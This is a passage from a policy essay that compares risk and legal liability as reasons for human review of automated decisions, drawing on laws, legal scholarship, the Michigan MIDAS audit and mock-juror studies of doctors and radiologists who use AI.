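In the earlier example, the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and each review costs $8. Suppose a wrong decision costs the organization an average of $400 in legal claims if nobody reviewed it, but only $200 if someone did. A reviewer who approves everything then saves the organization $10 per case (5% of $200), which is more than the review costs. Now suppose the people harmed can't sue. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors still produces an overall gain of $3 per case, but the organization pays $8 and gets nothing back.

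### Four predictions

Risk and liability often lead to the same policy, because people are most likely to sue over serious mistakes. The two explanations make different predictions in four situations:

- The law lets software make a harmful decision alone. An organization concerned about risk adds a reviewer anyway, but one concerned about liability doesn't. Blocking a bank account for suspected fraud is an example in Colorado, whose Act excludes fraud prevention.
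- A mistake would do little harm but could still lead to a legal claim, as when an insurer refuses to pay a $20 charge. Liability predicts a reviewer, while risk does not.
- The organization already has reviewers. If it cares about risk, it measures their catch rate. If it cares about liability, it only needs records showing that they reviewed the cases.
- Someone else accepts the liability, such as the AI's supplier. Liability predicts that the reviewer will disappear, while risk predicts that the reviewer will stay until the AI is safe enough without one.

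For each of nine policies, the table shows which explanation, risk or legal liability, each situation supports. The entries for laws describe an organization that does only what the law requires.

| Policy | Harm without exposure | Exposure without much harm | Measurement | Liability moves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules on automated decisions | Liability | Liability | Liability | Unclear | Mostly liability: a qualified reviewer frees the business from the rules, and nobody has to count errors |
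| Canada's directive | Risk | Risk | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly risk: an impact score sets the human role, though frequent litigation adds points |
| IRCC's rule that only officers refuse | Risk | Liability | Unclear | Unclear | Both: refusals do more harm and lead to court cases, but officers also check some approvals that no applicant would contest |
| California's SB 1120 on health insurance | Liability | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Both: wrongful denials can keep patients from care, but harmful approvals need no clinician |
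| Cigna's PxDx denials | Unclear | Liability | Liability | Unclear | Liability, if the reporting is right: batch signatures supplied the doctor that many states required |
| Utah's pilot with Doctronic | Unclear | Unclear | Risk | Risk | Mostly risk: physicians kept reviewing every renewal even though the company had insured its AI |
| LumineticsCore eye exams | Unclear | Unclear | Risk | Unclear | Cannot tell: the maker both tested the system and insured it |
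| Anthropic's usage policy | Risk | Unclear | Liability | Unclear | Both: it requires review of rejections that UK law lets software make, but no evidence that the review works |
| Amazon's reported "code safety reset" | Risk | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly risk: the reported reason was lost orders, not a legal duty |

Few of these policies require anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, which fits the liability explanation. But an organization that cares about harm might also fail to measure it, because planting errors to test reviewers takes work or because nobody realizes how many mistakes reviewers miss. Checking whether the criteria change when liability shifts would be a better test, but something else usually changes at the same time.

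### How the law rewards having a reviewer

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify three ways in which the law encourages organizations to add a person:

- The organization avoids regulation. A team at Duke University, for example, worked closely with regulators to make sure that its sepsis warning system counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.
- Someone else takes the blame. If courts hold the person in the process responsible, the system's designers benefit from including one.
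- The decision becomes harder to challenge. People who successfully challenge US government algorithms usually argue that the procedure was unfair, and an official's involvement weakens that argument.

An organization can get all three benefits from a reviewer who catches no errors. Some laws now make this harder. Colorado, for instance, doesn't accept a reviewer who defaults to the AI's output. But even these laws set standards for the reviewer's authority, knowledge and effort, not for how many errors the reviewer catches.

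Crootof and colleagues also list nine roles that lawmakers might want the person to play. Only two, correcting mistakes and keeping a failing system from doing damage, are directly about preventing harm. In the others, the person gives reasons for a decision, protects people's dignity, answers for the outcome, stands as proof that someone has done something, slows the process down, keeps a job or helps people use the system. Lawmakers rarely specify which role they intend, which makes it hard to judge whether a reviewer is succeeding. For example, a loan officer needs time with applicants if the job is to explain refusals, but time with their files if it is to catch errors.

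A lawsuit can lead to human review that reduces harm. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS that could accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations made this way were wrong, compared with 44% when a person was also involved. After a class action, the state agreed to have a person involved in every finding of fraud.

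A 44% error rate is terrible, but staff may still have caught most of the false accusations. Suppose both groups of cases started with 93 false accusations for every 7 true ones, and staff kept all the true ones. To bring the error rate down to 44%, they must have thrown out about 87 of the 93 false accusations, or 94%. The real figure could be much lower, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, adding a reviewer in Michigan probably reduced both the harm and the state's legal exposure, so the policy alone can't show which mattered more to officials.

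### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators had authority over the reactor, but the light misled them into believing the valve was closed, and they made decisions that worsened the accident. A benefits officer who sees a fraud score but not the mismatched records behind it is in a similar position.

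In a later, less clear-cut case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver could have braked, but federal investigators also criticized Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, and the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Punishing the driver addressed neither problem.

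*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also argues that many failures result from technical choices the reviewer can't control, so the law should assign responsibility without making the reviewer a scapegoat.

The argument is stronger for blame than for compensation. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so an insurer can't avoid liability just by showing that its claims officer made the mistake. A reviewer who works for someone else protects the organization more. For example, an AI supplier may benefit when its contract makes the customer's reviewer responsible.

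### Green's survey of government policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts from around the world:

| Approach | Documents |
|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 |
| Emphasize that officials keep their discretion | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 |

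Green criticizes these policies because most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that they make flawed systems look safe, and shift responsibility from the agency leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the staff who use it.

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. With so few correct matches, the safety of the process depended on the officers, and the department's leaders had chosen to rely on them.

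But the officers' involvement did not protect the city from liability. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay the man $300,000 and to stop making arrests based on facial recognition alone. This is some evidence against the idea that a human reviewer lets institutions escape responsibility, though the man had to sue, and the settlement came more than four years after his arrest.

Green's other main example is Eric Loomis, who challenged a Wisconsin court's use of a risk score in his sentencing. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed such scores as long as judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and if the score can change it, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry about errors and bias.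 The case fits the liability explanation well, since the judge's role protected the sentence from challenge without making the score more accurate.

The counts in the survey don't show how common each approach is among laws. Ten of the 14 documents that emphasize discretion concern risk scores for criminal justice or child welfare, which Green included because they were controversial. Green is also somewhat too pessimistic about reviewers. Staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and people tend to improve results on tasks they do better than the AI.

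Green wants agencies to publish evidence that human oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm for important decisions. Agencies would then have to measure something close to the catch rate, and would find it harder to use a reviewer only as legal protection.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who reject AI advice

Liability can affect how reviewers behave as well as whether an organization has them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, which was to provide either standard or unusual care.

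Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants, including 1,202 US adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts that they appoint themselves. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

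| AI advice and the doctor's response | US adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard care, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 |

When the advice was unusual, accepting it and rejecting it got similar ratings. Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI, because the law favors standard treatment. These results suggest that doctors take a greater legal risk when they reject standard advice.

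A radiology experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a similar pattern. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain:

| What jurors heard about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
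|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results were wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to follow the AI when it flags something. That may be good for patients if the AI is usually right, because missing a brain bleed is dangerous. But it also discourages radiologists from dismissing false alarms, which lead to more tests, anxiety and costs. When the AI flags nothing, a radiologist who agrees is no worse off in court than one working without AI, so fear of a lawsuit adds little reason to look harder.

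Error rates influence jurors, and a hospital that knows how often its AI is wrong could use this in court. Even a hospital that cares only about liability therefore has a reason to test its AI. It has much less reason to measure how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. If it found that they caught only 40% and didn't act on the finding, a patient's lawyer could use that against it.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The share fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result.

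These studies used short written cases, so participants didn't hear lawyers argue and didn't discuss a verdict with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers decide what to settle for partly by guessing what a jury would do, so the results could matter for those claims too.

### When the maker accepts liability

Crootof and colleagues note that the maker of LumineticsCore carries malpractice insurance because the system can report eye disease without a specialist. The American Medical Association has supported this approach since 2019, with a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

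This could support either the liability or the risk explanation. The specialist was no longer involved once the maker took responsibility, which fits the liability explanation. But the maker had also tested the system and obtained the FDA's authorization. A company that trusts its product should be more willing to insure it, so good test results could explain both the insurance and the absence of a specialist.

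Utah is a better test because Doctronic had malpractice cover for its AI from the start, while physician review was due to decrease in stages. If liability had been the only concern, the physicians could have stopped immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they were still reviewing every renewal in July, although the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's AI must hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. These criteria follow risk because they depend on the danger to the patient rather than on who would pay.

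Liability still hasn't completely moved to Doctronic. In an interview summarized by Stanford Law School, the law professor Michelle Mello said that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes, but that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. The State of Utah lists changes to the pilot's terms to clarify liability. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that responsibility must be clear before anyone considers reducing physician review. That request is reasonable whether the criteria follow risk or liability, because an injured patient needs to know whom to sue, and a company that expects to pay for injuries has more reason to prevent them.

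### Insurance that excludes AI

Businesses usually insure against some of their liability, but some insurers no longer want to cover liability from AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has written a broader exclusion for management and professional liability that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators to let them offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

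Suppose an employer's liability insurance excludes any use of AI. Its software ranks job applicants, a manager reads the files and chooses, and a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. The insurance probably wouldn't cover the claim, even though a manager made the choice, because the employer still used AI. The employer would have to pay for the mistake, so it has more reason to make sure managers catch errors. If the insurance excluded only decisions made without a person, the employer would have less reason to do so, because even a manager who approved the software's rankings without checking them could keep it insured.

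Insurers can also reward accuracy directly. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover through the start-up Armilla for losses caused by underperforming AI. Armilla first assesses how well a tool works, and the policy can pay out if the tool later performs below that level. A company buying this cover has to measure the AI's errors, but not necessarily what share of them its reviewers catch.

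### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can therefore owe compensation for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a court can presume a defect in some situations, such as when the manufacturer fails to produce evidence the court ordered.

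The directive reduces how much a reviewer at another organization can shield a manufacturer from liability. Suppose defective software misses a tumor and a radiologist carelessly approves the result. The manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. It can't use a contract to avoid its liability to the patient, and under the directive's preamble, a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe.

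If liability drives review policies, manufacturers of medical AI should now care less about whether a reviewer is formally assigned and more about whether reviewers catch errors. Researchers could test this by comparing what manufacturers tell hospitals about review before and after the change.

The directive will change little for hiring, lending or benefits. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a person who loses a job or a loan because of faulty software generally can't claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues for going much further, by shifting liability from the people who use AI to those who design it.

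### Can liability stand in for risk?

A defender of liability criteria can argue that the law already takes risk into account. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the US judge Learned Hand proposed a test of negligence. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

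This closely resembles the net-gain formula. An organization would be negligent if it skipped a review costing c that would have prevented a larger average loss, after allowing for the reviewer's mistakes. If everyone harmed could prove their case and recover their full loss, an organization that only wanted to avoid paying damages would choose the same reviews as one that cared about harm.

Most people who are harmed never make a claim. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal naviHealth's denials. A patient whose scan the AI wrongly called normal may not find out for years, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Legal damages also differ from harm, because the same injury usually costs a defendant more if the victim earned a high salary. Liability is therefore a better guide to risk when people can easily see the harm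 and trace its cause, as in a botched operation, than when the harm is hidden.

Being answerable may also make reviewers more careful. Mock jurors were less harsh toward the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein and colleagues expect this routine to also reduce anchoring and automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. The heart-sound trial shows that judging first doesn't always work, but a hospital that adopted it for legal reasons could still get better review.

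Most of the 37 studies that Mello and colleagues reviewed in 2020 found no link between greater malpractice liability and better medical care. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order unnecessary tests or write longer notes instead of making fewer mistakes. People who review AI decisions could respond similarly, by recording more about each decision without examining it more closely.

### Dignity and the right to be heard

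Some people want a human reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors and protects nobody from a lawsuit. Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of this argument. In the stronger version, letting software make an important decision about someone treats them as an object, so a human should decide no matter how accurate the software is. In the weaker version, human review is valuable because a reviewer can help the person affected, for example by listening to them, considering their circumstances and giving reasons they can challenge.

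The weaker version is more convincing because it makes clear what the reviewer should do. A claims officer who calls the claimant, hears their explanation and gives a reason may do some good even if the refusal stands, while one who silently approves the refusal does little for anyone's dignity. The weaker version also fits laws such as the GDPR better than risk or liability does, because those laws let people give their point of view and contest a decision.

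People also seem to see decisions as less legitimate when AI is more involved. But in the 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite for this, the source of the data mattered far more than who made the decision. People cared whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or bought it from a company that collects data for many purposes. A bank that wants customers to accept its decisions might gain more by changing what data it uses than by adding a reviewer.

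A reviewer can make a bad process seem more legitimate than it is. If a recruiter signs a rejection without reading the application, and the applicant accepts it because of the signature, the applicant has been misled and may be less likely to appeal.

### Cost and professional interests

Some policies have simpler explanations than risk or liability. Meta automated most of its product reviews to launch products faster, and Grab let software match drivers with passengers because there were too many matches for people to review. Saving money can also look like concern about liability. An agency that records each approval but never plants errors to test its reviewers may be protecting itself, or it may be using the only data its software already collects.

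Professional groups also have an interest in keeping people involved. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports licensing AI medical services, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that opposition to medical AI stemmed from economic interests and concerns about jobs. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, answered that the danger is real because patients' circumstances have often changed by the time they return after six months. For example, a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

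Meier's side has interests too. A co-founder of the software company Palantir founded the institute, and Doctronic's co-founder hopes AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients. Smith's point about blood thinners is a good one even if doctors also want to protect their work. Utah could check it by having physicians examine a random sample of patients after the AI renews their prescriptions, and counting how many had developed a condition the AI missed.
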